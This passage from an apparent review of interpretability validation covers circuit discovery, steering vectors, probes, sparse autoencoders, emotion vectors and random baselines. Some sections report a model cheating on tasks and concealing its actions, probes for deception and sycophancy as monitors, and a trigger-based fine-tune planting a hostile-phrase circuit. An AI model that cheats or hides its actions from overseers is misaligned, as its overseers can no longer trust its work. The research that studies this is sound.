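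This makes every overlap above harder to interpret. ACDC has to choose among connections that can replace one another, and small changes in the prompts can alter its choice. Two different methods could also differ only in which of these connections they choose, so a Jaccard similarity of .03 does not establish that they found different mechanisms. It does show that neither list is the unique set of connections behind the behavior.

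Differences in method can also explain disagreements between separate research projects. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods too different for a direct comparison.

A matrix could compare circuits by their behavior instead of their overlap. Researchers would take the circuit that each method finds for each task and test it on every task. If two methods find the same mechanism, their circuits should succeed and fail on the same tasks, even if they contain different connections. The test must keep only the connections that the method selected. Many studies also keep every other connection leaving the selected components, which could make almost any two circuits appear to do the same job. Bayat Makou and colleagues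 found that keeping these extra connections raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

Faithfulness scores also need margins of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides confidence intervals for them and reports that some apparent differences between methods have no statistical support, in tests that included circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest version guarantees a margin of ε with probability 1 − δ if the number of tests n satisfies

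n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

A margin of .05 at 95% confidence requires 738 tests, and a margin of .01 requires about 18,400. The formula is conservative, and it applies only if the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. Asiaee gives wider intervals for researchers who check results as they arrive and stop when the evidence looks strong enough.

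## Experiments that find and steer the same concept by several methods

Concept directions are easier to enter in the matrix than circuits are. A technique that finds a direction for extraversion can also find one for agreeableness, given suitable examples, so researchers can measure many traits by the same few methods with little extra work. The directions are also all vectors in one space, whereas circuits may consist of different kinds of parts.

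Researchers often compare two directions u and v by their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = uᵀv / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they are opposite. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in size, or .016 for d = 4,096. The alternative is to use texts as the cases, project the network's activity on each text onto both directions, and correlate the scores. The two comparisons can give very different answers.

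### Five personality traits and two kinds of direction

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) looked for directions for the Big Five personality traits inside Llama 3.3 70B. The model answered a 50-item questionnaire in the role of each of 406 fictional characters and explained each answer. The answers gave each character a score on each of the five traits. The researchers then put the explanations into prompts, asked the model ten general questions and recorded its activations at every layer.

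Their main method was regression. For each trait and layer they fitted

s = wᵀa + b + error,

where s is a trait score, a is the average activity for all characters with that score, and w is the direction. They compared this with singular-value decomposition (SVD), which finds the direction along which activity varies most and ignores the trait scores.

Regression directions for different traits overlapped little. Directions for the same trait agreed reasonably well whether the activity came from the last token of the prompt, the average over the prompt or the average over the response. SVD directions for different traits, by contrast, tended to align, and they were almost orthogonal to the last-token regression directions.

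SVD finds the largest source of variation among the same 406 characters, which will be much the same whichever trait a researcher has in mind, so its directions should align across traits. It is not a second measure of extraversion, so this result only looks like a serious failure of convergent and discriminant validity. The agreement between token positions is more encouraging, but it is closer to reliability than to validity because the characters, scores and regression are the same.

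The low overlap between regression directions is weaker evidence of distinct traits than it seems. Ten items scored from 1 to 5 allow at most 41 different totals, so each regression has at most 41 averaged points to fit thousands of weights. Many directions fit such data equally well, and which one the regression produces depends partly on the fitting procedure.

Orthogonal directions can also give nearly identical scores. Suppose activity has two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances of 100 and 1. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but the scores they produce correlate at

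(100 − 1) / (100 + 1) ≈ .98,

because the first coordinate dominates both. To test whether the five directions measure five traits, researchers would need to correlate their scores over a common set of texts.

The regression directions generalized beyond the questionnaire. They separated adjectives describing the high and low ends of each trait, most clearly in the middle to late layers. Steering with them worked less consistently. In a forced-choice test, the model picked five statements about itself from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. Adding the extraversion direction from the averaged prompt steadily shifted its choices from one set to the other. The last-token and SVD directions did not steer reliably.

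Even the successful direction had no visible effect when the prompt described an extraverted character. It made little difference to open-ended answers, such as accounts of a difficult decision, but Frising and Balcells judged those by inspection and could have missed a subtle effect. Half of the forced-choice statements came from the questionnaire that supplied the trait scores, so that test is closer to the original measurement.

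The forced-choice test covered only extraversion. Running it for all five traits under each of the five directions would give a 5 × 5 table of effects. If the extraversion direction also made the model choose agreeable statements more often, its effect would be less specific to extraversion than it now appears.

### Opposed directions with the same effect

Low cosine similarity is no better as a guide to what two steering vectors do. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behavior cannot reveal a unique direction for a concept. They begin with a linear approximation. Adding αv to the activity changes the model's output scores from o to about

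o + αJv,

where the matrix J holds the rate at which each output score changes with each coordinate of the activity. Suppose some vector v₀ has no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv,

and steering with v + v₀ has the same effect as steering with v. Such vectors exist whenever the rank of J is less than d, the number of coordinates. Their proposition is that infinitely many different directions then have identical effects, within the approximation.

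For example, if the output depends only on the first of two coordinates, the vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2) change it by the same amount, yet their cosine is (1 − 4)/5 = −.60. If two methods returned these vectors for one concept, a matrix of cosines would show strong disagreement even though both interventions have the same effect on the output.

How far this applies to real networks has to be tested. J changes from prompt to prompt, so v₀ must have no effect for any prompt. Language models also have far more output scores than coordinates, so J can have full rank, and then no exact v₀ exists. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that J's effective rank is low, meaning that many directions have almost no effect.

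They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they subtracted the average activity on 50 prompts from the average on 50 contrasting prompts to get a vector v. They then added a random unit vector orthogonal to v, generated text for 100 new prompts with and without it, and scored the trait with automatic classifiers. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible.

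With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. In a larger test with 50 random vectors, seven of the ten combinations of trait and model averaged below 0.2, and the other three were between 0.24 and 0.29. They also compared v with the first principal component of the activity, the direction along which it varies most. These are some of the results:

| Trait and model | Cosine between the two vectors | Cohen's d between their effects |
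|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Llama | −.54 | 0.19 |
| Agreeableness, Llama | −.33 | −0.07 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | −.32 | −0.10 |
| Formality, Llama | .20 | 0.23 |
| Politeness, Qwen | .27 | 0.25 |
| Politeness, Llama | .32 | 0.09 |

The two most similar effects in this table come from vectors with negative cosines or a cosine of only .32, so geometry predicts behavior poorly here. But a small d could mean either that the vectors have the same effect on the trait or that neither has much effect. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, and reversing it would turn a cosine of −.54 into .54. Comparing each result with unsteered text and with the reversed vector would help resolve these ambiguities.

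The orthogonal-perturbation test has a similar weakness, because an orthogonal vector can still change the output. Adding an orthogonal vector of the same length as v shifted the group's own output scores by 54 to 105% as much as steering with v had, whereas a true v₀ would not have shifted them at all.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that replacing v with a random vector shifts the scores more than the orthogonal addition does. The addition produced only 47 to 73% of the shift from replacement. But replacement both removes v and adds a new vector. If these two changes are equally large and unrelated, the expected ratio is 1/√2, or about 71%, by Pythagoras's theorem, and the ratios for Qwen were 67 to 73%. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that the output ignores orthogonal directions.

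Their estimate of the ineffective space also has a built-in bias. They looked for directions in which activity barely varied over 200 prompts, but 200 prompts can span at most 200 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so at least 95% of the space would show no variation whatever the network did. They acknowledge that they have not shown that this space is the one that J maps to zero.

The experiments therefore support a conclusion narrower than the proposition, namely that different vectors can leave one trait score nearly unchanged while changing the output in other ways. Even this conclusion has exceptions, since the standardized difference (d) reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness in a further test. The paper attributes this to noisy classifiers, but random noise would ordinarily make d smaller.

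A low cosine between two methods' directions is not enough to reject convergent validity, so researchers should compare the two vectors' effects on several traits. Adding an orthogonal vector might not affect formality but still change politeness, and only a test of both traits would detect this.

### Reading a concept and writing it

A direction can also detect a concept well but steer it poorly. The benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 concepts to test methods on both tasks, including prompting, fine-tuning, linear probes, supervised steering vectors and sparse autoencoders. Linear probes scored 0.940 for detection, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.098 for steering, on a scale from 0 to 2.

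The steering score is stricter than an ordinary average. A language model rates each text 0, 1 or 2 for how well it follows the instruction, includes the concept and reads as fluent English. The benchmark combines the ratings as

score = 3 / (1/instruction + 1/concept + 1/fluency),

so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. Any other text scores at least 1. An average of 0.098 therefore means that at least 90% of the probe-steered texts failed on one count or another.

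A probe can read a concept well and steer badly because reading and writing require different directions. Let c be the strength of a concept and n unrelated noise. Suppose the first coordinate of the activity is c + n and the second is n/3. Subtracting three times the second coordinate from the first recovers c exactly, so the best probe has the direction (1, −3). But the concept affects only the first coordinate, so its direction is (1, 0). The cosine between the two directions is .32, and steering along the probe mostly changes a coordinate that the concept does not affect.

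Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, draw the same distinction for sparse autoencoders, citing a 2014 neuroimaging result by Haufe and colleagues. The encoder detects features, while the decoder holds the directions that represent them. So if an accurate probe steers poorly, that is weak evidence that it found the wrong concept.

#### What the benchmark scores could fill

One way to build a matrix from *AxBench* is to treat each concept as a case. Each of the 500 rows would hold one concept's detection and steering scores under every method. Five methods that can do both tasks would give ten columns and 45 correlations between them. Of these, 20 would compare two methods on the same task, 5 would compare the two tasks under one method, and 20 would compare different tasks under different methods.

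The traits in this matrix would be how easy a concept is to detect and how easy it is to steer. If the same concepts were easy to detect with both probes and sparse autoencoders, the two methods would converge on detectability, though they might still be responding to different features of the texts. Like the matrix that Li and colleagues computed for explanations, this matrix would validate evaluation measures more than claims about particular concepts.

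To treat the concepts as traits, a researcher needs each method's scores on the same set of texts. Accuracy figures are not enough, because each one reduces those scores to a single number. With 500 concepts and two methods, the matrix would contain 499,500 correlations, and only 500 of them would be between different methods measuring the same concept. Using fewer, closely related concepts, such as several sports, would make the matrix easier to read and the test harder.

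High detection scores make some convergence almost certain. If two sets of scores each correlate at .9 with the true labels, they must correlate with each other at .62 or more. But methods trained on the same labeled texts could learn the same irrelevant cue, such as a writing style, and their agreement would make them look more valid than they are.

#### A better choice of features

The original benchmark found that sparse autoencoders steered poorly compared with simple alternatives. Jørgensen and Hansen show that this result depends partly on how researchers choose and label the features. They used Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and labeled autoencoder features with the tags users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, they labeled a feature "baseball" if it was active mostly on posts with that tag. They also chose the steering strength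 separately for each feature.

With these changes, features from several of the forums steered about as well as the benchmark's LoRA baseline, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. Prompting remained better, but it also improved with the new labels, so some of the gain probably came from simpler concepts and not from the autoencoder. On the rating for the concept alone, which is a fairer comparison, the gap between feature steering and prompting mostly closed.

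Jørgensen and Hansen's selection step included a measure of how strongly each feature affects the output. Removing this measure reduced performance only modestly, so features chosen by what they detect also tended to steer toward the same concept. This is better evidence that reading and steering agree than the probe results are. However, the language-model judge sometimes gave a concept score of zero to text that clearly matched the label, an error that could affect every steering method at once.

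### Two behaviors with a common axis

Mahadik and Skapars (2026) measured two related traits, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* They asked Llama 3.2 3B to answer questions in roles such as spin doctor and whistleblower, and averaged its activity for each role. One method for finding a deception direction subtracted the average for honest roles from the average for deceptive ones. Another took the first principal component across roles. They did the same for sycophancy, then tested the directions on five data sets for each trait.

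Both methods separated harmful from harmless behavior on data sets that were not used to find the directions. The choice of roles probably explains why the principal component succeeded here when SVD had failed in the Big Five study. When researchers select roles for being either deceptive or honest, that difference is likely to be the largest source of variation. The design itself therefore produces some of the agreement between the two methods.

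Mahadik and Skapars also combined the roles for deception and sycophancy into a single harmful-behavior axis. Probes that used the leading components of the combined roles often transferred better between the two behaviors than probes trained on raw activity. This is useful for a monitor that should catch both, but it is a problem for telling them apart, because part of each score may reflect a general tendency toward harmful behavior or a willingness to play an unpleasant character.

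Correlating the deception and sycophancy scores from both methods on the same texts would measure this overlap directly. Sycophancy may also need to be divided, because its data sets formed two clusters and probes trained on raw activity from one cluster did poorly on the other. The researchers leave open whether such clusters reflect distinct states of the model or the way they built the axis.

### Do 171 emotion vectors measure 171 things?

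The largest set of related traits comes from Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion. They then averaged the model's activity over each emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the main patterns of variation found in neutral text.

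Several results suggest that the vectors distinguish between emotions. In 12 scenarios that implied an emotion without naming it, such as a dog's death or a break-in, the vector for that emotion generally responded most strongly. The "sad" vector promoted words such as "grief" and "tears", while the "afraid" vector promoted "panic" and "terror". The "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers when a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol than when the user reported taking 1,000 mg, although the prompts differed by only one digit.

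Much of the variation was nonetheless common to many emotions. The first principal component of the vectors explained 26% of the variance and correlated at .81 with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is). The second explained 15% and correlated at .66 with ratings of arousal, or intensity. The remaining 59% could include differences between specific emotions, but also noise and quirks of the stories. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this structure surprising, and expect that even a simple analysis of the emotion words might reveal it.

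#### Reading and steering correlate at .85

The paper's strongest evidence that the vectors matter comes from the model's preferences among 64 activities. The model chose between every pair, and each activity received an Elo score, a rating used in chess, based on how often the model preferred it. These scores correlated at .71 with the "blissful" vector's response to each activity and at −.74 with the "hostile" vector's response. Steering with "blissful" on half of the activities raised their scores by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303.

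When they repeated this with 35 emotions, the correlation between a vector's response and the model's preferences predicted the effect of steering with that vector (r = .85). The agreement is much closer than *AxBench* found for linear probes. A likely reason is that the emotion vectors are differences between averages, which describe how activity changes with the emotion, whereas a probe's weights also have to cancel noise.

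The .85 correlation is good evidence that the vectors influence stated preferences, but it doesn't show that there are 35 separate influences. Pleasant emotions may all raise preference and unpleasant ones all lower it. If the reading and steering results each correlated at .92 with valence and had nothing else in common, they would still correlate with each other at .92 × .92 ≈ .85. Repeating the analysis among pleasant emotions alone, or after removing the part that valence predicts, would test whether the vectors have more specific effects.

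#### Different stories, different arousal

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, changed the method while keeping the emotions fixed. They extracted all 171 vectors from two open models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, using stories written by each. The table gives the highest correlation that any layer reached between the first component and valence, and between the second component and arousal:

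| Model studied | Author of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Apertus | .72 | .17 |
| Apertus | Gemma | .76 | .45 |
| Gemma | Apertus | .79 | .21 |
| Gemma | Gemma | .83 | .41 |

The valence correlations hardly depend on which stories are used, but the arousal correlations are at least about twice as high with Gemma's stories. Because this happens in both models, a model's familiarity with its own writing can't explain it. van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories contain stronger cues to arousal. Alternatively, arousal may have moved to a different component, since in Claude it occupied a mixture of the second and third components, depending on the layer.

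These figures compare each set of vectors with human ratings but don't compare the two sets with each other. For each model, a researcher could score the same texts with all 342 vectors and correlate the scores across the two sets. This would give 171 correlations for the same emotion and 29,070 for different emotions. If "afraid" from one set correlated as strongly with "angry" from the other as with "afraid", the vectors would not distinguish fear from anger.

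*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) describes a smaller test of the shared dimension. It builds a valence direction from four positive and four negative emotions, compares it with a separate sentiment direction, and calculates how much of the sentiment direction lies in the space spanned by the eight emotions. It also trains probes to predict whether a text is positive or negative from its eight emotion scores.

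#### Emotions or situations

Even clearly separate vectors could have the wrong names. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that Claude's vectors look more like knowledge of emotion concepts than emotions at work. They point out that in people, the neural signature of an emotion varies between occasions, and fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model has subjective experience, and use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behavior that these concepts drive. A matrix could show that the fear vector differs from the anger vector, but that result would fit both interpretations. Measuring attention or how long an effect persists would do more to distinguish them.

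In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) proposes instead that the vectors track situations. Stories about desperation are often also about running out of options, so a vector extracted from them could reflect either, and the extraction method does not separate the two. Sofroniew and colleagues concede that details of the stories may still affect the vectors.

Peiris draws on Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In the card's analysis of preferred tasks, emotion probe activity correlated with arousal at .35 to .43 across models, but with valence at only −.14 to .22. Anthropic concluded that the probes were tracking engagement more than positive feeling. These correlations are the clearest sign that vectors with different names share an arousal dimension, though even the highest, .43, accounts for only 18% of the variance. The result also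 differs from that for Sonnet 4.5, where pleasant emotions were associated with preference.

In Mythos Preview, activation of the "desperate" vector rose while the model was failing at a task and fell when it found a shortcut, even an illegitimate one. In Sonnet 4.5, steering toward "desperate" increased cheating on tasks without making the text sound desperate, while steering away from "calm" increased cheating and made the text visibly agitated. Vectors for paranoia (an emotional state) and perfectionism (a personality trait) both made Mythos Preview more cautious about destructive actions. Peiris argues that a change in how the model perceives its situation explains all of these results more simply.

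The functional-emotion account can accommodate some of these findings. A person might also feel relief on finding a shortcut, and might cheat out of desperation without sounding desperate. The overlap between paranoia and perfectionism is harder to dismiss, but two vectors can have similar effects on one behavior and different effects on others. The situational account is also flexible, because almost any pattern of activity can be matched to some situation after the fact. Testing it requires measures of the situation that don't depend on the emotion vectors.

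Sparse autoencoder features could supply such measures. As Peiris notes, the system card reports both autoencoder features and emotion vectors for destructive actions, but only autoencoder features for episodes where the model concealed its actions, and only emotion vectors for the task failures. The proposed test would report both for all three. If the emotion vectors stayed flat during concealment while features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, monitoring emotions would miss an important kind of misconduct.

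That result would not show what the "desperate" vector measures during a failed task. To find out, researchers would need to test whether features for running out of options rise before the vector does, and whether they predict cheating better. The card compares one feature, for unsafe and risky code, with the emotion vectors and finds a cosine of only about .13 with the nearest ten. Correlating their activity over the same episodes would be more informative, since directions with a low cosine can still rise and fall together.

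## Tests with a known answer and proofs that several circuits can be right

Agreement between methods is useful evidence only if methods that agree are usually right. Two methods can agree on a mechanism that the network doesn't have, or disagree when both have found something real. Researchers can check for false agreement in cases where they already know the answer, either because there is nothing to find or because they planted the mechanism themselves. Disagreement between two correct methods is harder to deal with, because it means that a network may have more than one correct circuit for the same task.

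### Labels without meaning

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried their random-label check on probes that predict parts of speech from the activity of ELMo, an early language model. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, in roughly the tags' real proportions. A word keeps its random tag in every sentence, so a probe can learn the tags only by recognizing words and memorizing the tag of each. They called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity:

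| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the large nonlinear probe learned the random tags almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same type of probe did slightly better with random answers (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the network. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

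These figures also show how much agreement can come from shared training labels. If the linear probe and the large nonlinear probe learned the same random tags with these accuracies, both would be right, and so agree, on at least 71.2 + 92.8 − 100 = 64% of words. The same calculation for the real tags gives at least 94.5%, and only the margin over the random tags is evidence about parts of speech.

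Critics have questioned whether the random tags are really absent from the network. Each random tag depends only on the word, and the network's activity records which word is present. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. Judged by control tasks, it would be the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggest the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds that the random task is unlike real grammar. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it has only one random tag, so the best strategy for the random task is to memorize each word's tag.

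A control is more useful when it tests for a specific shortcut the probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might detect only position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of .284 for Llama 3.1 8B and .263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores .5 and perfect separation scores 1. The difference was positive for all 50 probes, so they detect more than position.

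### Networks without training

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, removed the learned mechanisms from the network instead of the meaning from the labels. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on copies of each model whose weights were replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and on each model before its first training step. In a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared, so its activity had no consistent link to the text.

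A large Llama model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and used its descriptions to judge whether markers in other texts highlighted the right words. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores for the trained and random networks largely overlapped, while the control with random inputs stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues also found that such scores separated trained from random networks in a one-layer transformer.

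A high score for a random network isn't necessarily a mistake. Random weights still pass on information about the input word, and one feature in an untrained network responded to the word "papers". That description of the feature is correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned something about papers.

Heap and colleagues found a measure that did separate the networks. For each feature, let p_t be the share of its total activity that falls on token t. The entropy

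H = −Σ p_t log p_t

is 0 if the feature responds to a single token and grows as its activity spreads over more of them. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, where features responded to ideas such as economic development. In random networks it tended to stay low. They call this a preliminary measure of abstractness, because a feature can also respond to many tokens without having any clear meaning.

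In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomized parts of the autoencoder. In their most successful baseline, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least .8 with its random starting direction. This baseline nearly matched ordinary autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B in interpretability (.87 against .90), in detecting concepts with single features (.69 against .72) and in editing facts (.73 against .72).

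The directions in this baseline are only partly random, because one that starts at right angles to a real feature can turn far enough to reach a cosine of .6 with it and still satisfy the .8 limit. A stricter baseline fixed the directions completely. In one comparison, it matched a trained autoencoder at detecting concepts, with both scoring .70, but it scored only .57 to .62 on editing, while the autoencoder scored .72 to .74. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score .5. The editing score therefore distinguishes learned directions from random ones. The detection score hardly does, because among tens of thousands of random directions, some will match almost any concept by luck.

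Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, mainly the most common ones. So two autoencoders could reconstruct the same activity equally well with the wrong features, and good reconstruction by both would not be convergent evidence for either set of features.

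### Maps that fit almost any algorithm

Some claims say that a network carries out a particular algorithm. To test one, researchers look for an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rearranges the activity h so that one block of φ(h) holds the value of a variable in the algorithm. They replace that block with the corresponding block from another input, undo the map and let the network finish:

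h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with one block taken from φ(h_other)).

The score is again interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps with the predicted result. Most researchers allow only linear maps.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test is empty without some such limit. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
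- Different inputs produce different activity at every layer.
- At every layer, some pattern of activity can produce each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit, in order, into the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task has a map with perfect accuracy. Roughly, the network's activity identifies the input, so a flexible enough map can look up the input, calculate the algorithm's variable and write back activity that produces the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

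The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. For indirect object identification, the proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. With nonlinear maps, Pythia models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy. On a simpler task, which asks whether the members of two pairs match in both pairs or in neither, a small random network reached more than 80%.

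Linear maps were a better test. In a model with 410 million parameters, their accuracy roughly followed the model's ability as training progressed and came close to 100% only at the end. But their accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's, so linear maps may also learn part of the task. Testing on new names is a simple safeguard, since the nonlinear maps failed when the training and test prompts had no names in common. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists. For an algorithm that copies the first input, accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map, probably because the nonlinear map was too small.

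### Adding an absent trait to a matrix

Researchers can use random labels or random networks to test for a trait that should be absent. For concepts, they could label the training texts at random, train a probe on those labels, and pick the autoencoder feature that matches them best. They would then score new texts with both methods and place the two columns of scores alongside those for the real concepts. If the columns for the random concept correlate, both methods have picked up the same accident in the training texts, such as a topic that happened to have one label more often than the other.

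For circuits, the researcher could make a copy of GPT-2 Small with random weights and score its 144 heads by patching and by weight inspection. Suppose the two sets of scores correlate at .75 for the indirect-object circuit in the trained network. A correlation of .05 in the random copy would make the .75 good evidence of something learned, while a correlation of .60 would suggest that much of the agreement didn't depend on a learned mechanism.

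This comparison would also help with the ambiguity in invented matrix B, where the correlations could come from circuits that share heads or methods that share a bias. A trained circuit and a random copy cannot share learned heads. If their scores correlate across the 144 positions, the cause must be something that randomization preserved, such as a head's layer or the general size of the weights there.

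Even in the random copy, some heads affect the output more than others, and two sound methods should agree about which ones. High agreement in a random network therefore shows that the methods' agreement is weak evidence of learning, but it doesn't prove that the methods are faulty.

### Mechanisms that researchers planted

Other tests start with a mechanism that researchers know is present. A tool called Tracr compiles a written program into the weights of a transformer, and a collection called InterpBench supplies partly artificial models with known circuits. The known circuit can serve as an extra column in a matrix, with a 1 for each component that belongs to it. Suppose two methods correlate with that column at r_a and r_b. If their errors are unrelated, they should correlate with each other at about

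r_a × r_b.

If two methods each correlate at .70 with the truth and their errors are uncorrelated, they should correlate with each other at .49. If they correlate at .80, their errors are correlated too. An ordinary matrix has no column for the truth, so it can't directly separate shared error from shared accuracy.

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, brought the idea closer to ordinary models. They fine-tuned language models to write a hostile phrase whenever the prompt contained a trigger, and let the examples of that behavior change only a designated set of units in a small block of added weights. The circuits their search found lay mostly within this set, far more than chance would predict. Researchers know the circuit must be in this set, but not which of its units produce the behavior, so the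 result is better evidence that the search leaves out the wrong units than that it finds all the right ones. The result also comes from units that the researchers designed to be easy to interpret.

The best-known general comparison is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), which covers four tasks and five models. Gradient-based attribution and methods that learn which connections to keep did best at locating circuits. Distributed alignment search, which learns an alignment map from labeled examples, did best at locating variables. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual neurons.

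These rankings depend on how the benchmark defines success. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), it scores circuits by their faithfulness over a range of sizes, and it scores variables by whether interventions have the expected effect. A method can do well on both without matching a known list of components. In the shared task, nonlinear methods located variables substantially better than linear ones. They may have found concepts that linear methods miss, but Sutter and colleagues' results suggest that some of the gain could come from the flexibility of the maps. For circuits, combining several sets of scores helped, as one would expect if their errors partly cancel.

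#### A better circuit with a worse score

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness can be used to tell which of two circuits is better. They took known circuits from ten InterpBench models and circuits previously found in ordinary language models for four tasks, including indirect object identification and greater-than. They then swapped some of each circuit's components for others to produce many rivals of the same size.

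For each circuit S, faithfulness F(S) measured how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's on one set of prompts. A second score, Q(S), was the share of the full model's answers that the circuit reproduced on new prompts. Faithfulness misranks a better circuit B and a worse circuit W if

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

The table gives the share of pairs of altered circuits that faithfulness misranked, depending on what replaced the signals from outside the circuit:

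| Replacement | Four tasks in ordinary models | Ten InterpBench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Activity from other prompts | 4.4–7.8% | 0.7–16.3% |
| Average activity | 6.2–24.7% | 1.1–21.6% |
| Zeros | 18.6–53.4% | 8.4–70.2% |

Replacing activity with zeros could do worse than chance at picking the better circuit. On one InterpBench task, it ranked a worse rival above the known circuit in 72% of comparisons, and those rivals reproduced on average 61 percentage points fewer of the model's answers. When the replacement was activity from other prompts, rivals ranked above the known circuits in at most 9.3% of comparisons, and the average loss was below half a percentage point. However, this second method has an advantage because Q also uses it.

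The ranges for the two groups of models overlap heavily, so the artificial models seem to be a reasonable guide to ordinary ones for this failure. Faithfulness also misranked 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs among circuits that real discovery methods (EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a pruning method) found in the ordinary models, even when the replacement signals came from other prompts. Geng and colleagues suspect that the replacement signals cause the misrankings, because the retained components must work with inputs they would not normally receive. Restoring some of the normal signals reversed 96 of 100 misrankings that they selected for the test. Two discovery methods that both optimize faithfulness can therefore agree on the wrong circuit.

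Researchers also use circuits found by people as the known answer. For example, *S^3martCirc* (2026) calls a published circuit for predicting acronyms the ground truth and reports that a new method recovered four of its eight components. But people also used interpretability methods to find that circuit, so the 50% recovery rate measures agreement between methods. It would measure accuracy only if the published circuit were complete and the only correct one.

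### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's criteria single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, and it computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

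They first searched for circuits and then for interpretations of them. They ran every possible sub-network with the rest of the network removed and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they worked forward through the layers and listed every logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with each neuron's activity. An interpretation was valid if every neuron had a gate that followed from the gates before it.

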